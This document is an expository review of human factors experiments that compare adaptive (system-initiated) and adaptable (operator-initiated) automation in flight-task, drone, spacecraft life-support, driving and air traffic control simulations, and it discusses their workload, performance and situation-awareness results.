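# Adaptive versus Adaptable Automation: Experiments on Who Should Initiate Control Shifts

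## What are adaptive and adaptable automation, and why compare them?

In both adaptive and adaptable automation, a machine's share of a job can change while the job is under way. The system starts the change in adaptive automation, whereas only the human operator can start it in adaptable automation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have compared the two mostly in simulations of flying, process control and the supervision of unmanned vehicles.

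In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues built one system of each kind. Students did pilot-like tasks on a screen, using a joystick to keep a drifting green circle on a set of cross hairs while also watching four gauges and pumping fuel between tanks. The machine sometimes took over the tracking task, which was the one done with the joystick. In the first experiment, scalp electrodes recorded the student's brain activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), and a computer used it to calculate an engagement index, 20 × beta / (alpha + theta), where the Greek letters stand for the signal's power in three frequency bands. The index covered a sliding 20-second window and was updated every two seconds. When it moved away from the student's average from practice, the system switched the tracking between manual and automatic to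 push it back, and the student could not make the switch. The second experiment used no electrodes. Students who felt their performance slipping could press the space bar to have the machine track for ten seconds, after which they had to use the joystick again.

### From fixed to shifting automation

The idea of moving tasks back and forth between people and machines came out of problems with fixed automation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reviewed those problems for the US Navy in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. They accepted that automation had let airlines cut the cockpit crew from three to two without much extra work for those who remained, but they worried about the attention it demanded. They quote McDaniel's 1988 argument about fighter cockpits, which concerns a machine that handles a critical function but is not perfectly reliable. A pilot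 who watches the machine continuously can step in about a second after it fails, while one who is busy elsewhere needs several seconds to notice the failure, work out what has failed and decide what to do. In many situations, that delay would lose the aircraft. The pilot therefore has to keep watching the machine, so automating the function frees no attention for other tasks.

Having too little to do is also a problem. Passive watching is dull, and people are bad at it. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, underload can be as disastrous as overload, because attention slips and the operator loses track of the situation.

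In 1992, it was less clear how poorly people monitor automated systems than the design debate assumed. A 1981 experiment reviewed by Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who only watched a tracking system were slower to detect a sudden change in its behaviour than people who were steering it. A 1987 experiment with a queue-sorting task found the reverse, but its participants were watching a replay of their own earlier work, which may have helped them. The reviewers suspected that watching might impair detection only in continuous tracking. The brain-based system and the space bar both shifted control of this kind of task.

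The proposed remedy was to let the division of labour vary. Parasuraman and colleagues trace the concept to a 1976 proposal by the engineer William Rouse. Rouse also compared static and dynamic allocation of responsibility in *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, using failure detection as the example. In *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, Chu and Rouse (1979) proposed a mechanism that treated the operator's work as a queue of tasks waiting for service. When the human workload became excessive, the computer would start taking decisions too, and it would stop once the load was acceptable. A threshold governed the switch, so the system initiated the change even in the original scheme.

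Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation fixed to suit the average pilot wastes the skill of a superior one, who could have kept flying by hand. Automation that adjusts to each pilot's momentary workload would let both fly manually at moderate load, maintaining their skills and involvement, and would relieve each of them only at a peak. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments on the idea in the mid-1970s ranged "from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", though by 1987 they had become fairly positive. According to the 1992 review, nobody had yet shown reliably, in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, that shifting automation worked. After two decades of experiments, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, still listed the relative merits of system-based and user-based adaptation among the field's open issues.

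### One pair of words, several meanings

A control shift is a change, during operation, in which tasks the machine performs or how much of a task it performs. The terms "adaptive" and "adaptable" distinguish systems by who starts these shifts. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) credits the distinction to Oppermann (1994) but uses "adaptive" for both kinds. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) defines the two terms together as support that designers do not fix in advance and that varies with context during use.

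A more troublesome clash comes from Mark Scerbo's 2001 taxonomy, in which only the user can start changes in an adaptable system, while either the user or the system can start them in an adaptive one. Most experimenters use "adaptive" more narrowly, to mean that the system starts the changes and the operator cannot. This was also true in the experiments by Scerbo's own team, where the students wearing scalp electrodes could not change the mode themselves. "Mixed initiative" is a clearer name for an arrangement in which either party may start a shift. The definition affects how to interpret a result, because an advantage for adaptive automation in the narrow sense means that the system chose the moments better than the operator did, while in Scerbo's sense it could just mean that two sources of initiative are better than one.

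### Starting, authorising and reversing a shift

Even in the narrow sense, "adaptive" and "adaptable" specify only who starts a control shift. Systems with the same label differ in who has to approve the shift and who can undo it.

In a consent design, the system proposes a shift and waits for the operator to agree, while in a veto design it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Feigh and colleagues describe a similar pair, management by permission and management by exception, and note that moving from one to the other changes who has final authority over tasks but not how the tasks are assigned. Military designers had drawn a comparable distinction by 1985. Under emergency logic, detecting a surface-to-air missile within critical range would trigger a response without the pilot. Under executive logic, the system would run all the steps leading up to the decision and leave the last input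 to the pilot. The system initiates the process in both cases, but Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the pilot's consent wherever possible, with exceptions only where failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, later treated the authority to invoke automation as a matter of degree.

Reversal deserves more discussion than it gets, as a current research platform shows. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes software that can hand a task to the machine in two ways. It can flash a light behind a switch when performance drops below a threshold and let the operator decide whether to flip the switch. Or it can force the handover and lock the switch until a set time has passed or performance has stabilised.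 Many comparisons of "adaptive" with "adaptable" automation change the answers to all three questions at once.

| Arrangement | Who starts the shift | Who authorises it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, EEG switching | The system | No one | The system |
| Bailey and colleagues, space bar | The operator | The operator | A timer, after ten seconds |
| Vogl and colleagues, suggested handover | The system proposes it | The operator | The operator |
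| Vogl and colleagues, forced handover | The system | No one | The system, on a time or performance criterion |

Students pressed the space bar to switch to automatic control, but a timer switched it back after ten seconds, so the condition was adaptable in one direction only. Ten seconds was the average length of an automatic period in the EEG experiment. Using the same length made the two set-ups more alike, but it meant that the students did not choose how long the help lasted.

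Control shifts can differ in what they change as well as in who initiates them. A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from fully manual to fully automatic. McDaniel's scale has ten levels. At the sixth, the machine displays a pending action and needs the pilot's consent, and at the ninth, the pilot can watch but not intervene. This scale mixes the amount of automation with the authority over it, and Feigh and colleagues object that levels in general are a poor guide to authority. A stage of automation is the kind of work the machine does: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, or acting. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, an American missile-defence system that automates the first three stages heavily and leaves acting largely to people. Separate experiments are needed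 to find out which of these settings work best when they change during operation.

An adaptive system also needs a trigger. This may be a critical event in the mission, a drop in the operator's performance, a model of what the operator is doing, a physiological signal such as the EEG, the state of the system or its surroundings, a time or place, or a combination of these.

### How the experiments work

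Much of the laboratory work uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, usually MATB or MAT for short, which Comstock and Arnegard created at NASA in 1992. Its appeal is practical: it resembles the multitasking of a cockpit, and people who are not pilots can learn it quickly. It has four subtasks, which run at the same time:

- In system monitoring, the operator watches lights or gauges and presses a key when one departs from normal.
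- In tracking, the operator uses a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target.
- In communications, the operator listens for a call sign and sets a radio to the frequency that follows.
- In resource management, the operator switches pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level while they drain and pumps fail.

Laboratories modify the battery freely. Bailey and colleagues left out the communications task and changed the monitoring task so that the automation normally corrected gauge deviations and the student had to catch the ones it missed. It missed 10% of deviations for half the students and 35% for the rest. The students were therefore supervising one fixed automated system while a second one switched on and off.

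AutoCAMS, the other recurring environment, simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft cabin. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. The operator supervises them, diagnoses faults and takes over when a controller fails, usually alongside secondary tasks such as logging a reading at fixed intervals. AutoCAMS is slower than the MATB and requires more reasoning, so control shifts tend to involve automated help with diagnosis or fault management, whereas in the MATB they typically involve steering.

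Experimenters usually measure workload, the mental demand that a task puts on the operator, with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). The operator gives six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did the task. Operators can't fill it in while flying, so experimenters pause the simulation or wait until it ends. Bailey and colleagues gave it once, after three 15-minute trials, so a single score covers 45 minutes that included both quiet and busy periods. Vogl and colleagues avoid this by using a cruder scale, a single rating from 1 to 10 that the operator gives when a tone sounds at regular intervals.

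Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The standard test is the freeze probe, and its best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation, blanks the screen and asks about the simulation's current state. In the EEG and space-bar experiments, the screen went blank at the end of each trial, and students reported the values on five of the extra displays around the main tasks. They knew beforehand that they would be asked about those displays. Such a score mostly measures perception and is little evidence of whether someone understood the situation or knew what the automation was doing.

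The last tool is the yoked control, a participant who receives the schedule of control shifts that another participant produced and cannot influence it. Yoking holds the number and timing of shifts constant within each pair. This matters because shifts have effects of their own, whoever starts them. Periods of automation give relief, and rapid cycling between manual and automatic control may, as Parasuraman and colleagues suggested, keep people from settling into either. If one group had more automation than another, we could learn little from any difference between them about who should initiate the shifts.

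Yoking tests different things in different designs. When participants are yoked to another person's EEG, the shifts fit that other person's brain activity and neither person has to decide when they happen, so the comparison tests whether matching the timing to the individual helps. Participants yoked to another person's key presses also get ill-fitting shifts, but they are spared the work of deciding when to press. If they do worse than the people pressing the key, the better timing was useful, and if they do better, the effort of deciding probably outweighed the benefit of the timing. Yoking within each experiment doesn't make the two experiments comparable, because the students with electrodes and the students with the space bar were different people on different schedules.

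### Two opposing predictions

One prediction is that choosing when to shift control takes effort. To use a space bar well, operators have to monitor their own performance and judge when help would be useful, while doing their other tasks. Because attention is limited, performance on those tasks should suffer. Bailey and colleagues expected their brain-based system to do better because it matched the task to the operator's state without asking for input. Feigh and colleagues also note that operator-initiated shifts take time and attention that the operator may not have. The scheduling studies they review suggest that this problem is worse under pressure, because very busy people do not plan ahead, and when time is short, working out the best moment for a task cancels the gain from good timing.

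The opposing prediction is that operators lose awareness and trust when the automation overrules them. Operators form a mental picture of what the automation does, and that picture can become wrong without warning if the automation changes its own role. Billings and Woods objected in 1994 that adaptive automation could make the whole system less predictable. Parasuraman and colleagues, who advocated adaptive automation, took the concern seriously enough to recommend that the pilot stay in charge and always know what the automation is doing. They also recognized that asking for the pilot's consent would itself add to the pilot's workload.

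Both predictions could be right because they concern different measures. If the first is right, operators who switch control themselves should have higher NASA-TLX scores and perhaps neglect side tasks. If the second is right, operators whose system switches for them should do worse on freeze probes, react late or wrongly after an unexpected shift, and be less willing to rely on the system.

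## Which gives better performance and lower workload in direct comparisons?

Few experiments have compared adaptive and adaptable automation directly. Most studies of adaptive automation compare it with manual control or with automation that never changes. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2006 review in which Kaber and Prinzel saw substantial evidence that adaptive automation improves on those baselines but could not report the same for adaptable systems.

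Neither adaptive nor adaptable automation has performed better overall in direct comparisons, and the workload results conflict. In a cockpit-like set of tasks and in drone supervision, operators reported higher workload when they switched the automation themselves. In a process-control simulation, strain was highest among people whose automation reacted to their performance. In a driving simulator, workload differed only on bends.

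### The cost of deciding when to press a key

Bailey and colleagues tested 40 students with the EEG system and 40 with the space bar, and excluded four from each experiment who could not manage the tasks. Of the 36 who remained in each, 18 controlled the switching, through their brain signals or through the key, and 18 were yoked controls. The group means were as follows (for errors and workload, lower is better):

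| Measure | EEG switching | Yoked to the EEG group | Space bar | Yoked to the space-bar group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel-management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Gauge failures caught | 86.6% | 77.1% | 88.8% | 81.7% |
| Freeze-probe answers correct | 68.1% | 60.7% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

Students with the space bar rated their workload 15 points higher, or about one standard deviation, than students with the EEG system. If the two arrangements were equally demanding, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = .006). It is the only significant difference between the groups in the NASA report. The EEG group's tracking and fuel errors were both about 12% lower, but errors varied so much within each group that these differences could easily be due to chance.

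The two groups came from separate experiments, so differences between the two batches of students could account for part of the gap. The yoked controls allow a partial check. If the second batch had tended to give higher ratings, its yoked controls should have rated their workload higher than those in the first experiment did. They rated it slightly lower, at 60.5 compared with 63.3.

Comparing each group with its own yoked controls shows that most of the workload gap came from the burden of using the space bar. Students with the space bar rated their workload 13 points higher than their yoked partners did (p = .016). Students whose EEG controlled the switching rated theirs 4.7 points lower than their partners did, which was not a significant difference. There is little sign that the EEG-controlled shifts came at especially good moments, because students whose shifts followed their own brain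 activity did not differ significantly on any measure from students whose shifts followed someone else's.

Students who could press the space bar for help also managed fuel worse, with an error of 182.8 compared with 127.7 for their yoked partners (p = .002). Both groups had the same amount of help, so Bailey and colleagues attributed the difference to the effort of deciding when to ask for it.

Students whose control shifts followed other people's key presses had the lowest tracking and fuel errors and the best freeze-probe scores of the four groups, even though that schedule was not tailored to anyone. Triggering shifts with a simple timer might have worked as well as using the electrodes, but the team did not test this.

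The extra workload probably came from continually considering whether to press the key, since students generally pressed it rarely. Most had the machine do the tracking for only about 7% of the 45 minutes, or some 19 presses, though a few had it on for up to 40%. Bailey and colleagues also suspected the ten-second limit. A longer period of automation, or one that the students could end themselves, might have been easier to manage.

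Within the space-bar group, students who switched more often tracked worse and reported more workload. The number of switches accounted for 69% of the variance in tracking error and 29% of the variance in workload. Bailey and colleagues concluded that invoking the automation distracted people from tracking, but poor tracking could instead have caused the switching, since students were told to press the key when they felt their performance slipping. The percentages are also less certain than they look because, judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis apparently counted each of the 18 students three times, once per trial.

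The EEG system had one advantage over its yoked controls, among students with high "complacency potential". The researchers divided students into high and low scorers using a pre-test questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automated devices. High scorers answered 54.5% of the freeze-probe questions correctly and low scorers 73.3%. The deficit was concentrated among high scorers who received someone else's switching schedule. High and low scorers did about equally well when their own EEG drove the switching. This interaction was significant (p = .015), but it is based on groups of about nine students.

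The two published accounts disagree about awareness in the main comparison. *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), the version in *Human Factors*, states that students with the EEG system were more aware of the gauge settings and had a lower workload than students with the space bar. The NASA report gives a difference in awareness in the same direction, but not a significant one. Its percentages correspond to 184 correct answers out of 270 with the EEG system and 174 with the space bar, a modest gain of ten across 18 students. The NASA comparison ignored complacency potential, which had accounted for a good deal of the variation in these scores, and an analysis that included it could have detected a smaller difference.

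Earlier studies with the same engagement index made EEG switching look better for performance, but their comparisons were more favourable to it. As Bailey and colleagues point out, Freeman and colleagues compared a system that steadied engagement with one designed to drive it to extremes. Prinzel and colleagues found that their system improved tracking by about 15%, but they compared it with fully manual tracking. Neither comparison could show whether EEG-based switching is better timed than switching by the operator.

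### A slower main task and a better side task

A drone experiment that Kidwell and colleagues published in 2012 tested the same people under both arrangements instead of using separate samples. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe it as part of a series of Air Force studies. Participants supervised several simulated drones. Their jobs included assigning imaging tasks to the aircraft, checking the routes and analysing the pictures. Only the image analysis varied in its level of automation. In the adaptive condition, software compared the participant's performance on several tasks with preset thresholds and adjusted the level accordingly. In the adaptable condition, the participant could select a level at any time in a window on the screen.

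When participants chose the level of automation themselves, they took slightly longer over each image and reported a higher workload, but they did slightly better on a separate change-detection task and felt more confident in their decisions. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may keep people involved and alert to unexpected events.

The drone results are nearly the reverse of the space bar results. Deciding about the automated task with the space bar went with worse performance on another task, whereas in the drone simulation another task improved and the automated one slowed down. One possible reason is that the space bar directed students' attention to their own tracking from second to second, while picking a level for image analysis meant considering the whole mission. The drone differences were slight, though, and a different mix of tasks might have reversed them.

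Participants' choices depended strongly on personality. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level of automation, a veto design, while less extraverted people chose a medium level, a consent design. The adaptable condition therefore included several different systems, and its average combines people who delegated most of the image analysis with people who approved every answer.

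If people differ this much, the best arrangement may also differ from person to person. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) raises the possibility of allocating tasks according to an operator's measured traits, likely errors and preferences, partly because a higher level of automation does not always lower workload. Extraversion alone would be an unreliable basis for allocating tasks, because in another experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, with 12 participants in the same simulation, the traits associated with good performance varied by task and by level of automation.

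### When the trigger is the problem

A 2012 process-control experiment by Sauer, Kao and Wastell provides evidence against what the earlier results suggested, that adaptable automation is the more demanding kind. They trained 36 people for three hours on AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft cabin, and then tested them for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise to create stress. One group set the level of automation itself. For the second group, the system changed the level in response to events in the simulation, and for the third, in response to the operator's performance.

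No group clearly outperformed the others, but each had only about a dozen people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. People who set the automation level themselves managed the system more actively and were more confident. People whose automation level changed in response to performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

This result is hard to explain by who started the shifts, because the system also started them in the event-triggered group, whose members did not report the same strain. The two adaptive groups differed in their trigger. Melman and colleagues relay the possible explanation that the performance trigger was not sensitive enough, so the level of automation rarely changed. Operators in that group would have had neither timely help nor the option of asking for it. A performance trigger also acts late, because the operator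 has to be doing badly before the level changes.

Confusing triggers can have a similar effect. In *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013) propose a hybrid, citing operational experience that neither adaptive nor adaptable automation is sufficient by itself. According to Melman and colleagues, participants in the Li team's comparison reported more workload when the machine initiated changes than when they did, liked the machine-initiated version less, and found its criteria for switching confusing or inappropriate.

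However, operators who controlled the level of automation often chose the highest one, which left them little to do. Their lower workload may have come from having more automation rather than from controlling it. Separating these explanations would require a yoked control group that received the same high level without choosing it.

The Air Force researchers found another fault while developing the trigger for their drone simulation. The first version raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun explain that performance at a high level was already good because the machine did much of the work, which made it hard for participants to meet the standard for returning to a lower level. Participants therefore spent most of their time at high levels, where complacency is most likely. The team changed the thresholds to make the level drop more easily. With the revised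 trigger, participants analysed images faster and more accurately than they did with a fixed level.

That improvement did not prove that the changes were well timed, because any change of level might refresh people's attention. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this with 24 participants. The level changed with performance in one group and with elapsed time in the other, at a rate taken from an earlier experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the performance-triggered group had more changes, so the groups differed in more than timing, and the team recommended repeating the comparison with yoked participants. Still, this is the second experiment, after the EEG one, in which fitting the shifts to the individual made no measurable difference to the average score.

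A better trigger may affect how people experience the automation more than how well they perform. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, used the same drone simulation to compare two ways of calculating the operator's performance. One gave more weight to high-priority tasks, and the other treated all tasks equally. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but participants with the priority-weighted trigger tended to think the changes in automation matched how well they were doing, and the automation surprised them significantly less. A comparison of adaptive with adaptable automation that used the unweighted trigger would have made adaptive automation look more erratic than it needs to be.

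The 2025 meta-analysis *Teaming with Technology* reports a similar pattern for trust. Trust was healthier when events or the operator's state triggered the switching and when people could see what was happening and quickly override it. Performance-triggered switching carried risks if it was opaque or badly timed. The meta-analysis includes the Sauer experiment in its evidence, so it does not independently confirm the pattern.

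### Switching at the right place on the road

Melman and colleagues' adaptive system had a much easier task, since it only needed the car's position. They studied steering gain, which is how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel. High gain reduces the arm movement needed in bends but makes a car twitchy on a fast straight road. In their simulator, drivers had to turn the steering wheel 25 degrees to turn the front wheels one degree at the low setting, and 12.5 degrees at the high setting.

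Twenty-four people aged 22 to 30, 20 of them men, drove the same 14.3 km route four times at a fixed 100 km/h. Each time they swerved through slower traffic, then followed a straight empty road, then drove through a series of bends. The gain stayed low on one drive and high on another. On another drive, the car changed the gain at three preset places, and on the remaining one, the driver changed it with a button behind the steering wheel. The order of the drives varied from person to person.

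The button condition was a mild form of adaptable automation. Drivers started every change themselves, but an arrow on the dashboard recommended a change wherever the automatic version would have made one. Melman and colleagues wanted both versions to use the same information about the road. With the arrow, drivers needed less judgement than the space bar had required, but about ten of them switched to high gain for the bends before the arrow appeared.

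On the bends, automatic switching came out ahead:

| Measure on the bends | Fixed low gain | Fixed high gain | Car switches | Driver switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort rating (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.71 | 2.29 | 2.92 |
| Range of position across the lane | 3.31 m | 2.84 m | 2.81 m | 3.27 m |
| Average sideways speed | 0.374 m/s | 0.319 m/s | 0.312 m/s | 0.332 m/s |
| Share of time in high gain | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

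On the hardest part of the road, automatic switching had a significant advantage over driver-initiated switching in effort, position and sideways speed. It had no such advantage on the rest of the route. In traffic, drivers rated their effort lower when they did the switching themselves (1.83 against 2.25), though this could be chance. NASA-TLX workload scores for the whole drive were 28.8 with automatic switching and 31.0 when drivers used the button, which was not a significant difference either.

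Melman and colleagues give two reasons for the difference on the bends. Some drivers were in the wrong setting part of the time, and all of them had to put some effort into deciding when to switch and pressing the button. The wrong setting can't have been common, since drivers used high gain 93% of the time, and one person who drove all the bends in low gain accounts for more than half of the remaining 7%. But the range of lane position depends on the widest swing to each side, so even a short time in the wrong setting could widen it. A single lapse has less effect on average sideways speed, and on that measure the driver-initiated version was much closer to fixed high gain than to fixed low gain.

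Fixed high gain did almost as well as automatic switching on the bends, and it required no decisions. On the straight road, however, drivers found it more effortful, rating it 2.21 for effort, compared with 1.46 for automatic switching and 1.63 for the button. Both variable systems let drivers avoid the wrong setting for the road, which made a bigger difference than whether the switching was automatic or by button.

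Drivers were divided over automatic switching, even though it took less effort. Twelve ranked it first among the four systems, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Nine ranked the button first, and only four ranked it third or fourth. When Melman and colleagues asked drivers to choose between the two, 13 chose the button and 11 chose automatic switching. In the thesis that includes the experiment, *Towards Proactive Adaptive Vehicle Settings*, Melman (2022) suggests that drivers valued the freedom to choose. With the button, someone who liked low gain could select it at the start and leave it there, whereas the automatic system imposed the supposedly best setting on everyone.

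These were ideal conditions for an adaptive system, because the experimenters had built the road and could place every switch in advance. Location can also work as a trigger outside a simulator. Melman later fitted a car with an eco mode that used recorded route data to restore full acceleration where drivers were likely to need it. Nine expert drivers who tried it on French roads reached their target speed faster than with an ordinary eco mode and used a similar amount of energy. The test didn't include a version in which drivers did the switching, so it doesn't show who should initiate the change.

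### Why the results differ

The effort each decision took varied widely between these experiments. A student who wanted a full minute of automatic tracking had to press the space bar six times, and every press interrupted a task that could go wrong within seconds. Drivers in the steering experiment pressed their button an average of five or six times in a drive of about eight and a half minutes. Each setting lasted until they changed it, and they usually pressed the button between bends, when they had a moment to spare. This may explain why the space bar raised overall workload by 13 points over the yoked controls, while the steering button added a little effort on one stretch of road. Operators in the drone simulation could choose a level and leave it alone, but they still reported more workload than under adaptive control.

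The adaptive triggers varied just as much. Automatic steering changed at the right places because these were known beforehand. The AutoCAMS performance trigger seems to have acted too seldom, and the criteria in the Li experiment made little sense to participants. The EEG trigger fell somewhere in between, because it relieved students of a decision, but on average its timing was no more useful to them than timing based on another person's EEG. Experiments will therefore tend to favour adaptive automation when they pair a good trigger with a laborious manual switch, and adaptable automation in the opposite case. The AutoCAMS experiment provides the most direct evidence for this, because it included two adaptive groups with different triggers and only one of them was worse off.

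Training may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Bailey and colleagues gave their students 20 minutes of practice, and the drivers had five minutes to get used to the simulator plus two minutes before each condition. Beginners have to work out when to switch while they are still learning the tasks. After three hours on AutoCAMS, that decision may have become routine, which would explain why people who set their own level did not report the extra workload that the students with the space bar did. But none of these experiments compared short and long training on the same task. The slower pace of AutoCAMS could also make the decisions easier, regardless of training.

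Bailey and colleagues predicted that the extra workload of the space bar would eventually harm performance if people worked longer than the study's three 15-minute trials. The four-hour AutoCAMS test comes closest to testing that prediction. People who controlled the automation themselves performed about as well as the others, and the group whose automation responded to its performance was the most tired.

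## Which parts of a task should shift, and by how much?

The systems compared so far moved very different things between person and machine. Pressing the space bar handed over steering, the drone software changed how much of the image analysis the machine did, and the car changed a setting without taking over any of the driving. Researchers usually describe such differences using the four stages of automation in a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In this model, a control shift can move just one stage, either fully or partly.

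### Four ways to hand over an air traffic conflict

In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) used a simulated radar screen on which aircraft flew towards two airports with two runways each. Two aircraft were in conflict if they came within three nautical miles of each other, or if both were within 20 nautical miles of the centre and bound for the same runway.

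Suppose two aircraft are heading for the same runway. A controller without help asks each one for its flight details, notices the clash, chooses which aircraft to slow, hold or redirect, and sends the instruction. The simulation could automate one stage of this at a time:

| Stage | What the controller does by hand | What the machine does after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Asks each aircraft for its speed and destination | Sweeps a line around the screen and shows each aircraft's route, speed and runway for two seconds as the line passes |
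| Information analysis | Compares aircraft to find conflicts | Lists all aircraft in a table and marks those in conflict |
| Decision making | Chooses an instruction and the aircraft to receive it | Recommends both |
| Action implementation | Sends instructions until the aircraft land | Takes over all aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre and keeps them apart |

The level of automation is a separate choice from the stage. At the decision stage, for example, the machine could list several options, recommend one, or pick one and tell the controller afterwards.

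Real aids don't fit the four stages neatly. The decision aid in this simulation also pointed out conflicts, which is analysis. The automatic tower at the last stage had to make decisions as well as carry them out, so using it was closer to handing over the whole job in one part of the airspace.

### How much automation, and for how long

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had people do a control task and a monitoring task together. The machine helped with the control task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and people did it by hand for the rest. The switches between machine help and manual control followed a fixed schedule and did not respond to workload. Kaber's *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* (1997), which appears to describe the same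 experiment, had 30 participants.

The level of automation had the most influence on the control task and on situation awareness. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave them better awareness, but this did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time under automation had the most influence on workload ratings and on the monitoring task, which people did better when automation was on for longer. However, low-level automation did not give its best results at the longest automation time, so the two benefits were not additive.

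Johnson (2025) cites this experiment as evidence that intermediate automation improved performance, but Kaber and Endsley credit low-level automation with that.

These results are relevant to the Li experiment, in which operators who controlled the level of automation often chose the highest one. Differences in the level of automation or the time spent under it can change performance or workload, regardless of who does the switching.

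### Shifting one stage at a time

Each level in that experiment changed several functions at once, including monitoring, planning and acting, so it could not show which of them mattered. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, separated them. Forty students, in five groups of eight, cleared aircraft for landing on a radar screen that was mostly hidden. They searched it through a small movable window and clicked on each aircraft twice, once to make contact and once to issue the clearance. One group worked entirely by hand. Each of the others had one kind of help, which came and went:

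- For information acquisition, the machine moved the window around the screen.
- For information analysis, it displayed a table of the aircraft and their details, including possible collisions, in random order.
- For decision making, it displayed a shorter table with the most urgent aircraft at the top.
- For action implementation, it issued the clearance automatically after the first click and showed how far each aircraft had got.

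Performance on a second task determined when the help turned on and off. Students had to notice when a pointer left the green part of a gauge and push it back. Kaber and colleagues used their scores to estimate how much attention the students had left over from the aircraft task. The help turned on when a student's score fell one standard deviation below that student's average in practice, and turned off when the score rose one standard deviation above that average. Students had no warning of either change.

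Automating the second click seemed to work best. While the automation was on, students in that group cleared a larger share of aircraft than students with other kinds of automation, though the overall difference between groups was only marginally significant (p < .1). In the second of two trials, they also did better during their manual periods than students who never had automation. Kaber and colleagues concluded that the automation had influenced how they worked by hand. With only eight people per group, a few especially able students could also have produced this difference.

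The analysis table made students do worse on the gauge task than they did without it. With the table on, they also caught fewer pointer deviations than students with automated searching or clearance, probably because the table gave them more to read and think about. The trigger was meant to turn help off once the help had freed attention and raised the gauge score. Because the table lowered the score instead, an already overloaded student could get stuck with a table that added to the load.

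However, the comparison was uneven because students with either table had six aircraft on screen at a time, while students with automated searching or clearance had five. Kaber and colleagues chose these numbers partly because participants in pilot tests who had the tables cleared every aircraft when there were fewer. The extra aircraft took away some of the tables' advantage, so the tables may have been more useful than the results suggest.

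### Awareness and the periods after help ends

Perry and colleagues added a test of situation awareness. Eight people completed two half-hour trials in each of the five modes, including fully manual control. The screen went blank three times per trial, and participants answered nine questions about each of the three aircraft most important at that moment. A sketch showed where those aircraft were, so participants did not have to recall the positions.

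Participants scored significantly higher at reporting the current state of the aircraft with the sweeping line than with any other aid or with manual control. They also seemed to understand the situation slightly better during manual periods than during automated ones (p = .062). These p-values are probably too low, because the analysis seems to have counted all 240 freezes as independent observations even though they came from only eight people.

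While help was on, participants landed the fewest aircraft with the analysis table. They had more conflicts with the decision aid than with the table, perhaps because they waited for its recommendations. During manual periods, they landed more aircraft in trials with the sweeping line or the table than in trials with the decision aid or the automatic tower. Perry and colleagues suggest that people needed time to return to their own way of working after the decision aid switched off.

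The decision aid stayed on longer than the others, and Perry and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why participants landed so many aircraft with it. It could also explain the extra conflicts. The manual periods must have been shorter, which could explain why participants landed few aircraft in them.

The decision aid may also have had a delayed benefit. While it was on, participants did worse on the gauge task than with the automatic tower. But during the manual periods, they did better than in the trials with the sweeping line, the tower or no help. Following the recommendations may have left them with fewer conflicts to sort out later. Measuring workload only while the aid was on would miss any such benefit.

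Together, the two experiments most strongly support shifting information acquisition. Shifting action implementation also helped, although Perry's participants landed fewer aircraft by hand in the trials with the tower. Shifting information analysis helped least, and the results for decision making were mixed.

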